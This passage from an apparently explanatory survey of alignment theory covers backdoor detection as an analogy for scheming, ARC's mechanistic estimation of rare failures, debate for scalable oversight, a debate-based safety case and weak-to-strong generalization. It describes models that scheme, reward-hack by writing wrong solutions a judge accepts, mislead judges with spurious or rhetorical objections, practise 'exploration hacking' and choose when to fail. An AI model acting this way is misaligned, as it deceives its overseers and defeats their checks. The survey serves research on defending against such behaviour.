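To see why this works, take trees with at most 1,000 leaves and let ε be 2^(−60). Suppose the trigger reaches depth k in the original tree and depth k* in the backdoored one. Any input that matches the trigger on the bits checked along both paths reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on it too. These inputs make up at least 2^(−(k + k*)) of all inputs. The trees may disagree on at most a share ε of inputs, so k + k* must be at least 60, and one of the depths must be at least 30. A leaf that deep receives at most about one input in a billion, and the original tree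 has at most 1,000 leaves, so a random trigger has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching such a leaf there. The trigger therefore almost always reaches depth 30 or more in the backdoored tree, where the defender can see it.

This defence takes no longer than running the tree once. Any learner would need many examples, and nobody knows whether decision trees can be learned efficiently from random examples alone. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence "mechanistic" because it looks at how the function computes its answer instead of comparing its answers on many inputs. They have not found a natural class of functions that can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently. The UK AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists finding such a class as a central open problem.

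Simple mechanistic checks can miss a hidden trigger. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a trigger that only one input activates, yet on random inputs every gate receives each possible combination of signals at least one time in eight. A defender who looked for unusual activity at individual gates would find none, and would have to rewrite the formula before this check could work.

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors mainly as an analogy for scheming. The original function stands for a cooperative model, the backdoored one for a schemer, and the trigger for a sign that training is over. The analogy's weak point is that the trigger is random, while a schemer's cue is whatever distinguishes real use from training. Relearning the model may then be useless, since the process that produced one schemer could produce another. A mechanistic defence might still work if it could detect the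 part of the model that distinguishes training from real use. Developers can also observe the whole training process, which the defender in the game cannot do.

### Does every surprising behaviour have a reason?

Mechanistic defences work only if there is something in the model to detect. A model might behave in an extremely unlikely way for no reason that anyone could ever identify, and then examining its weights would not help. ARC has tried to turn this worry into a precise question.

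Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* adapts an informal principle of the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect an explanation. The paper applies this principle to reversible circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations that turn 3n bits into 3n bits without ever giving two inputs the same output. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

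For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,000 such cases. The chance of none is about e^(−1,024), or one in 10^445. Some circuits have no such cases for obvious reasons. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones.

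The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that an efficient checking algorithm exists which takes a circuit and a proposed explanation, and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with the property, some explanation of moderate length makes the algorithm accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no explanation does.

These explanations are weaker than proofs, and ARC calls them heuristic arguments. The algorithm may accept circuits that lack the property, as long as these make up no more than 1% of random circuits. If the conjecture allowed no such errors, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. A typical heuristic argument gives a best estimate by treating quantities as independent unless someone has pointed out a connection between them. The estimate changes when someone points out a new connection, whereas a valid proof stays valid.

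In ARC's first version, the coincidence was that a circuit always outputs 1, and a checker could ignore the explanation and run the circuit on a few random inputs. The property ARC chose for the final version makes sampling useless when n is large, because even in a typical circuit only one in 2^n of the relevant inputs gives an output ending in n zeros.

The conjecture matters for interpretability research. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) write in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that its truth would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure. If it is false, they say, that would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that we should expect to find them inside AI models. ARC says a refutation might make it lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change its research direction.

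A proof of the conjecture would show only that an explanation exists, and finding it might be infeasible. ARC also doesn't expect people to understand the explanations, which are meant for algorithms. The UK AI Security Institute lists proving the conjecture as a research problem, but ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute it.

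Aaronson is sceptical and suspects that a network with the unlikely property may by default have it for a "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". Neither side has much evidence. ARC's belief rests on experience in mathematics, where people have found reasons for many coincidences, but those are also the coincidences they remember. Cryptography gives Aaronson some support because it can be used to hide a program's workings deliberately. This is consistent with the conjecture only if a short explanation still exists for someone who knows the secret.

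### Which random networks pose the question

Reversible circuits may differ from neural networks in ways that matter, so Dunbar and Aaronson looked for a version with random networks. In their version, an all-negative output stands for a catastrophe, and the coincidence is that no input from a large set produces one. This is surprising only if the network's outputs for different inputs are almost independent. If a random network gave nearly the same output for every input, it would be unsurprising that none were all negative.

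Which of these happens depends on the activation function σ, the simple nonlinear function that each neuron applies to its total input. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that outputs become nearly independent in deep, very wide random networks if and only if σ is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard bell curve:

E[σ(z)] = 0, where z is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Its average output is 1/√(2π), about 0.40, so it does not meet the zero-average condition. If two inputs produce uncorrelated values at one layer, ReLU gives both sets of values a positive average, which raises their correlation to about 0.32 at the next layer. Each further layer brings the correlation closer to 1. Subtracting 1/√(2π) from ReLU's output removes this average, and the correlation then shrinks towards zero with depth.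 The S-shaped function tanh meets the condition without adjustment because its positive and negative values cancel.

For most activation functions, the result requires a network's width to grow exponentially with its depth. It identifies the random networks for which the question makes sense, but it doesn't settle the conjecture.

### Estimating behaviour without running the model

The practical aim of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is to calculate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, then train the model to lower that figure. Its *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example of why knowing a model's structure could help. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is one in 10^18, so finding a case by random testing would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate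 each probability separately, using about 3 million runs in total, and multiply them.

Since 2025 ARC has organized its work around a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is roughly that for every type of network there is a "mechanistic" method that, given a suitable explanation of the network, estimates average behaviour at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. The explanation may be about as long as the network's list of weights. To stop the explanation from simply containing the answer, the method must answer a range of randomly chosen questions about the network.

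ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unseen cases resemble seen ones. Suppose structural reasoning suggests that a function averages zero over its 2^n inputs, but it gives 1 on all 100 inputs that someone checks. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic method would count only the 100 known cases and estimate 100/2^n, unless someone supplied a reason why the rest should also give 1. This precaution is sensible for a model that may be behaving well only because someone is checking, though it seems perverse for an ordinary function.

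The principle implies, for example, that researchers could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about their strategies, without having them play. During 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) found mechanistic methods that compete with sampling on several mathematical problems with random inputs. These problems include estimating the chance that a random logical formula is true and the permanent (a sum of products of entries) of a random matrix. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* treats these as cases of a general method, which performs one step of a calculation exactly, simplifies the result to keep it manageable, and repeats.

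The first result for neural networks came in May 2026, with funding from the UK institute's Alignment Project. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a particular multilayer perceptron with random weights when its inputs follow a bell curve. A multilayer perceptron is a plain network in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer.

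The method tracks cumulants, numbers that summarize a probability distribution. The first cumulants are the averages, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a bell curve. The method starts with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known. At each layer, it calculates how the weights change them, then approximates the effect of the activation function. After the last layer, it reads off the network's average output, without ever running the network on an input. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many weakly related signals, so the totals stay close to a bell curve and a few cumulants describe them well. If the method tracks cumulants up to order K, its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K as the width n grows.

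Wu and colleagues prove that the method reaches a given accuracy about n times faster than sampling for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, provided the accuracy target is strict enough. They tested it on ReLU networks 256 neurons wide. For the same amount of arithmetic, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they began to do worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to order four. They often do worse in actual running time because the researchers did not optimize the code.

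The results on rare events are more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of the network so that its average output was the probability of crossing a threshold. Sampling with N runs is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1/N. Their method used about as much arithmetic as N = 5,695 runs, and it estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N, or about one in 570,000, to within 30%. It outperformed every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N.

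Because the estimates change smoothly with the weights, they can also guide training. Training on a good estimate of a rare disaster's probability could make the model avoid it, even though the disaster may never occur during ordinary training. Wu and colleagues tested this on a harmless task, training a small network to imitate a random one. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

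### From random networks to trained ones

A random network has no goals and can't scheme, so these results are only a starting point. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares them to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the estimate after each step of training. This is much harder because the method leaves out some departures from a bell curve, and training can make those departures important. The method would need extra information about which ones to track. It would also have to deal with the inputs people give to a chatbot, which follow no known formula.

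Depth is a problem for the existing methods even on random networks. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd opened a public competition to improve the methods, with at least $100,000 promised in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). The organisers acknowledge on the contest page that the existing methods "break down as the depth grows".

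*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says that the group does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case in which a network has learned structure. It adds that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". A related idea, detecting when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, is mostly on hold because nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture.

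The same account explains why ARC wants to watch training instead of analysing only the finished weights. If someone can hide a program's workings so well that no efficient method can recover them, the finished weights may not contain enough usable information. An observer who recorded each piece of structure as training added it would not have to recover it later. Developers cannot yet use this approach on a trained language model, but they can already use the 3/n rule and extreme-value forecasts.

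## Supervising systems more capable than their supervisors

A developer who searches a model for rare failures has to be able to recognize them. That gets harder as AI systems take on work that people can't check, such as a proof thousands of pages long or a large change to a complicated program. If people rate such work anyway, training rewards whatever looks right to them. Scalable oversight is the problem of giving accurate feedback to systems more capable than their supervisors. In most areas of alignment, theorists have analysed methods that engineers already used, but complexity theory supplied one of the main proposals for scalable oversight before experiments tested it.

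### Interactive proofs

Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those for which a computer can check a "yes" in polynomial time, given the right evidence. Whether a very large sudoku has a solution is an example, because a completed grid is much easier to check than to find. PSPACE, which theorists believe to be far larger than NP, contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is deciding who wins a game with a limited number of moves if both sides play perfectly.

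In an interactive proof, a weak verifier checks the claims of a powerful prover by questioning it. Suppose a friend claims that two brands of cola taste different, but you can't tell them apart. You toss a coin in secret to decide which brand to pour, then ask your friend to name it. Someone who tastes no difference has only about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row, so you can verify the difference without tasting it. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a polynomial-time verifier can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE by questioning a prover with unlimited computing power.

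In alignment, however, the standard for a good answer is usually human judgement, which nobody can write down as a formula. A verifier can only ask people and treat their answers as the output of a black box. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that Shamir's theorem is false for computations that can consult a black box. Efficient checking becomes possible again if two provers compete.

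### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems by having them argue. In this zero-sum game, two copies of a model answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination, because each debater has a reason to raise the strongest objection to the other's choice.

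The link to complexity theory comes from treating the judge as a polynomial-time procedure H. A judge who only reads one adviser's argument x can settle questions of the form "is there an x that H accepts?", which are the problems in NP. If an opponent can reply with y, the question becomes whether there is an x that H still accepts after every possible y. With more rounds, it becomes

there is an x₁ such that, for every y₁, there is an x₂ such that, for every y₂, … H accepts.

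If the number of rounds in a debate can grow polynomially with the size of the question, then for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge who reaches the right verdict when both debaters play optimally.

For example, suppose a computation takes 2^20 steps, or 1,048,576, and the judge has time to check only one. The steps might be entries in an account book, each of which changes a running balance. Everyone agrees on the opening balance. Alice states the final balance, and Bob says that it is wrong. They then repeat two moves:

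1. Alice states the balance halfway through the disputed entries.
2. Bob says which half contains an error, and that half becomes the disputed part.

After 20 rounds one entry remains, which the judge checks with one addition. If Alice's final balance is wrong, one of the halves must start from a correct balance and end at a wrong one. This is the first half if her midpoint balance is wrong, and otherwise the second. Bob picks that half every time, so the remaining entry contains a visible mistake. If Alice has told the truth throughout, every entry is correct. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one round.

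In a variant called cross-examination, Alice writes out the whole computation and Bob points to one mistake. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of such a debate the judge must read. For a logical circuit with 2^20 gates, 23 bits are enough. Twenty identify the gate that Bob disputes, and three give its output and two inputs. The paper also proves that the number of bits the judge must read grows only logarithmically with the problem's size, for every problem debate can settle efficiently.

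The first experiment, by Irving and colleagues, used a small image classifier as the judge. Two debaters, one honest and one lying, saw a handwritten digit, committed to different answers, and took turns revealing pixels until the judge had seen six. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% of the time after a debate. If the liar could change its answer during the debate, accuracy fell to 74.4%.

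### Arguments too hard to refute

In the account-book debate, Bob has to know the correct balance at every midpoint, so he has to do the whole computation. The 2018 theorem allows this because it assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. With realistic limits, refuting a lie can be harder than telling it. Barnes and Christiano called one form of this difficulty the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. They found it in experiments with human debaters, before theorists had a formal model of it.

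In the standard example, Alice claims that a very large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. She and her opponent, Bob, both know the claim is false, because a quick test can show that a number has factors without finding them. Alice divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of these ten claims must be false, but neither debater has an efficient way to find out which. If Bob challenges a range, Alice divides it into ten again. If he guesses each time, his chance of picking the false claim in all of the first six rounds is one in a million. The judge could run the quick test too, but the same trick works on questions where the debaters know that a claim is false and the judge can't check how they know.

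In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced "doubly-efficient" debate, which avoids the problem by making Alice write out her entire argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob can check each step, so Alice cannot hide a flaw. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. The protocol also works when people's judgements vary at random, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalized the main theorem for that case in the proof-checking language Lean.

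Such a debate requires long arguments. A programmer, for example, would have to document every piece of code so fully that the documentation already answered every plausible criticism. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation may be short in a form that an AI can judge but far too long to write out in a form that people can judge. Debaters would then have to explore only part of the long version by splitting claims into smaller ones, which makes obfuscation possible again.

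### Estimates instead of refutations

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed what Bob has to do. He no longer has to find the flaw in Alice's argument, only to give sensible probabilities. Each round works roughly as follows:

1. Alice divides the current claim into q subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true.
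3. Alice picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.

In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim. If Alice was right about the direction of Bob's error, she wins the difference between his probability and the verdict. Otherwise, she loses that amount. Earlier rounds reward her in a similar way for predicting how Bob's new estimates will contradict his previous one. She also gets an initial reward that is higher, on average, the more Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

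In the prime-number example, Bob can say that exactly one range contains a factor and that each has a 90% chance of containing none. Suppose Alice picks a range and bets that 90% is too low. She wins 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so on average she gains nothing. Bob has no idea where the factor is, but Alice can't profit from his ignorance because she has no idea either.

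The main theorem has two parts. Let d be the number of levels in the argument, and let ρ measure how sensitive its conclusions are to errors in the subclaims.

- If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does.
- Whatever Alice does, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to c/ρ^(d+1) + η, where c is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a small error.

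An Alice who is right on 60% of questions therefore earns at most about 60% of what an honest Alice could. In a second theorem, Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then plays his best response. In any such equilibrium, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, provided the assumptions about her knowledge and the argument's stability each fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions.

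An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Suppose a conclusion rests on ten subclaims and holds if more than half of them are right. It fails only if at least five are wrong, and the probability of that is at most 2ε, so ρ is 2. If the conclusion holds only when all ten are right, a single error is enough to overturn it, and ρ is 10. Scientific conclusions that draw on many separate studies are often like the first example, and mathematical proofs are usually like the second. If Alice knows only unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim. Instability therefore makes the protocol less useful but doesn't cause it to accept false claims.

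Stability greatly reduces the number of debates needed for training. With ten subclaims at each of six levels and ρ = 2, an honest Alice can earn at least 1/128, and training gets a useful signal from roughly 2^6 = 64 debates. If Bob challenged subclaims at random, he would need about a million debates to catch one hidden flaw.

The limit on Bob's own costs is much less encouraging. He may need a number of operations proportional to

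q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²,

where n is the length of the question, and each operation can run a copy of Alice's model. For ten subclaims, 2^(3q) alone is about a billion. If η is 1% of Alice's 1/128, the expression comes to about 6 × 10^19 times n. A much smaller Bob may be enough in practice, since this is only an upper limit. But the theorem's promise that Bob needs computing power comparable to Alice's is about how costs grow with the length of the question when the other quantities stay fixed, and the fixed part can be enormous.

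The proof constructs Bob with a method from online learning. Each step finds a test Alice could use to tell Bob's probabilities from the truth, then adjusts the probabilities to pass it. A regret bound limits how many adjustments are needed. Nobody can run this procedure, because each adjustment requires the right answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would have to find him. The first version of the theorem, from 2025, was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and repaired the error, and are coauthors on the corrected version of July 2026.

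### Experiments with human judges

To test debate, researchers need questions that they can answer and the judge can't. They either hide information from the judge or use a judge less capable than the debaters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes a weakness in each method. Hiding information doesn't impair the judge's reasoning, and a weak model may reason too poorly to follow a debate at all. Both kinds of judge may be unlike a person who supervises a superhuman system.

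Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates didn't improve people's answers to questions about a text. Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Khan and colleagues in 2024 found clear benefits when only the debaters could see the text. The benefit shrank when the judge could see the text too, so some of it probably came from debaters quoting useful passages.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied 507 human judges without hiding anything from them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as whether supersonic passenger flight ever became a real market. Each debater took three turns of at most 100 words each. The researchers selected judges so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Judges chose between two statements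 before the debate and again afterwards. The table compares the human judges with AI judges that were assigned no belief.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

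Only the gains for people and GPT-5.2 and the drop for Gemma were statistically significant. In a comparison group, people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the answers, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate therefore corrected some false beliefs that a lone adviser did not. But random guessing would score 50%, and with roughly 100 people in each group, 57.6% is not clearly better. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

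Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric can sway a judge when the evidence stays the same. Each of their 369 participants read a debate about a detective story, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to establish the effect of any single trick, and the researchers had kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one AI judge. They also never gave tricks to both sides. Two fully trained debaters would both use them, and the tricks might then cancel out or drown out the evidence.

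### Weaker models as judges

Whether an AI judge benefits from debate seems to depend on the critic. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming tasks or visual logic puzzles, and a second copy of it criticized each solution before a weaker model judged it. On a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, the critic improved verdicts by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarizing them. This pattern is plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish it.

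Elasky and colleagues also found that removing the rebuttals had no measurable effect, because a single critique provided nearly all the benefit. In the theory, debate is powerful because many rounds narrow a dispute to one small step. The experiments therefore support the general idea of adversarial criticism more than they support the theorems.

The weakest judges may do better when their advisers cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this scored 6.3 points higher with the weakest judge but 3.7 and 2.8 points lower with two stronger ones.

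All of these experiments used debate to reach a verdict, but the original proposal was to train models with it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with a smaller model as the judge and only source of reward. The trained model quickly became better at the problems than its judge. In ordinary training, it then learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. In debate training, the same model also learned to criticize solutions, and the judge read each criticism before giving its verdict.

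With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling, which matters more than the higher peak because, on tasks without known answers, a developer couldn't tell when to stop training.

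This result depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. In similar work from about the same time, Wells and colleagues found that accuracy rose but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

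### From theorems to a safety case

UK AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, wants to build on what it calls asymptotic guarantees. These are proofs that a training process will produce a system that meets some specification if it has enough resources, such as good human data, training time and network capacity. The proofs would form part of a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. A developer would have to defend four claims:

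1. Training has brought the AI close to its best possible play in the debate game.
2. With such play, the AI makes mistakes in only a small share of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate below ε.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

Aaronson objected that theorems about verification would first require a formal statement of what it means for an AI to do what we want. Debate partly avoids this problem by relying on people's judgement instead of a definition. Nobody has to define a good contract if a person can judge whether a particular clause means what Alice says it means. But the theorems define the correct answer as the one people would reach after an extremely long and careful review, and they don't establish that this is what people want. Buhl and colleagues exclude questions that involve value judgements. UK AISI also distinguishes correctness,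 which the theorems cover, from honesty. It would like a guarantee that the AI at least gives its best guess on questions that debate can't answer correctly, but a formal definition of honesty is still on its list of open problems.

Consulting people introduces their errors. To address this, the institute assumes that people are wrong on an unknown but small share of questions, and aims to design a protocol that reports uncertainty whenever that share of errors could reverse the conclusion. This assumption is weaker than assuming that errors are random and unbiased. It may still be too strong, because a debater could use the tricks that Liu and colleagues studied on almost any question. A commenter on the institute's agenda doubted that anyone can formalize systematic human error in advance, since describing it fully may be as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

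The first of the four claims is difficult because a theorem about equilibrium describes the best possible play, which training may not reach. The institute notes that learning theory guarantees convergence to a near-optimal solution only for convex problems, and training a neural network isn't one. A model might also engage in "exploration hacking", deliberately avoiding a strategy, such as revealing a strong counterargument, so that training can't reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues suggest training Bob further while Alice stays fixed. If her reward doesn't fall significantly, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. They admit that nobody yet knows how to obtain a real guarantee, and they expect to need new methods for examining a model's internals.

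They see an advantage in this approach because developers would not have to define scheming, only show that the model isn't passing up reward. However, a schemer that debates as well as it can in training passes up no reward either, so the argument then depends on what happens during deployment.

That leads to the objection that the institute itself considers most serious for guarantees of this kind. Learning theory usually treats the fraction ε of failures as random, but a capable model might choose when to fail. The reply is to use such a system only where no small number of decisions can do much damage, and to keep training it on its recent behaviour. Let D be the most harm that one decision can do, and let k be the number of decisions before the next round of training. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, is at most on the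 order of

D × k × √T.

If k is 100 and T is 100 million, this comes to a million times D, or 1% of D per decision. That may be acceptable if D is a spoiled experiment, but not if it is a catastrophe.

Buhl and colleagues try to keep D small by running the research system in a data centre with no outside connection. The system works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, sends back something like a research paper, and is then reset. People could also average over many of a model's outputs so that no single output is decisive. These precautions are sensible, but they come from ordinary security practice rather than the theory of debate. They also assume that the system isn't extremely superhuman. Buhl and colleagues conclude that a strong case of this kind is not yet possible.

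### Learning from a weaker teacher

Another approach gives the weak supervisor no help and relies on the stronger model to generalize beyond the supervisor's mistakes. Here the experiments came before the theory. Elasky and colleagues cite *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 paper by Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, as evidence that weak supervision is viable in principle. Burns and colleagues trained small models on correct labels, had them label new examples, and trained GPT-4 on those imperfect labels. On language tasks with a teacher at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between the teacher's performance and its own performance with correct labels. For example, if the teacher scored 60% and GPT-4 could reach 90% with correct labels, recovering half the gap would mean scoring 75%. An extra training term that let GPT-4 stick to its own confident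 answers raised the recovered share to nearly 80%. But on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to alignment, the basic method recovered only about 10%.

In 2024 Moses Charikar, Chirag Pabbaraju and Kirankumar Shiragur offered an explanation in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They considered tasks with numerical answers and measured the difference between two rules by their average squared disagreement. The student picks the rule in its class that is closest to the teacher's labels. If the class contains the true rule and every weighted average of its own rules, then

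student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit,

where the misfit is the difference between the trained student and the teacher. The proof is geometric. The student is the point of a convex set nearest to the teacher, and the truth is another point in that set. The angle at the student between the teacher and the truth must therefore be at least 90 degrees, and the inequality follows from Pythagoras's theorem.

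If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the misfit, or the student's disagreement with the teacher, is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. The student improves on the teacher because it can't represent, and so doesn't learn, some of the teacher's mistakes. Developers can measure misfit without knowing the right answers, but it shows an improvement only if the true rule is in the student's class, since a student that learns badly also disagrees with its teacher. A student flexible enough to copy every mistake has a misfit of zero and no guaranteed gain.

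Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. Abhijeet Mulgund and Pabbaraju extended the inequality in 2025 to other measures of error, including the one developers commonly use for classification. Hunter Lang and colleagues showed in 2024 that a student can correct its teacher if wrongly labelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours and the student treats neighbours alike. Marko Medvedev and colleagues proved in 2025 that a large student can outperform a small teacher when both are the same simple type of neural network and training stops early, and proved limits on the gain. In each case the teacher's mistakes have to be harder for the student to learn than the truth. Human raters' preference for flattering answers may not meet that condition, because it is consistent and easy for a capable model to learn.

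## Infra-Bayesianism and Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Most theorists who study reward hacking or debate adapt existing mathematics to a particular training method. Vanessa Kosoy, a former software engineer who is now a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel, thinks alignment needs new learning theory. Her learning-theoretic agenda is the most sustained attempt to extend learning theory for alignment. She set it out in 2018 and has worked on it ever since, often with Alex Appel.

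### The aim of the agenda

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) describes the aim as a general mathematical theory of agents, systems that build models of the world and use them to plan towards goals. With such a theory, researchers could prove that, under stated assumptions, a particular AI design does what its user wants. Kosoy compares this to cryptography, where a proof that a protocol is secure doesn't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password, but does reduce the question of security to whether the assumptions hold. She would also accept a precise, strongly supported conjecture in place of a proof.

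Kosoy starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI treats every computer program as a possible description of its environment and gives shorter programs more weight. It updates these weights by Bayes' rule and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, partly because some programs never finish and no general method can identify them. AIXI also takes its reward as given, cannot have goals about anything it doesn't observe, and is not part of the world it models. The agenda is largely a list of such defects and ideas for repairing them. Infra-Bayesianism, the best-developed part, deals with worlds too complex to be among the agent's hypotheses.

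### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which gives each of its hypotheses a probability. If the true hypothesis has a probability above zero, the agent's predictions about the results of its own behaviour eventually become accurate. That condition is the realizability assumption again, and an agent in the real world cannot meet it. An exact model of the world would have to include other people, other AI systems and the computer that runs the agent, so it would be more complex than the agent.

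Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives an example of what can go wrong. An agent assumes that a sequence of heads and tails comes from a coin with an unknown bias. After h heads in n tosses, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next toss. If the sequence actually consists of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the estimate keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds, however many tosses the agent sees. After 1,023 tosses, the last 512 of them tails, the agent gives heads a probability of about one third, and the next 1,024 tosses are all heads.

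A reader of Gelb's essay objected that a learner can sometimes identify the truth without being able to simulate it. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and gives the size of either the largest group that are all linked to one another or the largest group with no links. Both are hard to compute in general, but the learner can tell which one it is by asking about a single network of 50 points that are all linked, for which the answers are 50 and 1. Kosoy replied that such cases are contrived. She finds it extremely implausible that anyone could specify a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and contains an exact description of the universe.

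Agnostic PAC learning deals with this problem for classification by comparing the learner with the best rule available. There are fewer comparable results for agents, and they typically require a model that is approximately right in every situation, whereas realistic models are good in some situations and useless in others.

### Partial models

In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members. The set is a partial model, which describes some features of the world and leaves the rest open. Economists call uncertainty like that about the open features, to which one can't assign probabilities, Knightian. The agent rates each course of action by its expected reward under the distribution in the set that is worst for it, and takes the one with the highest rating.

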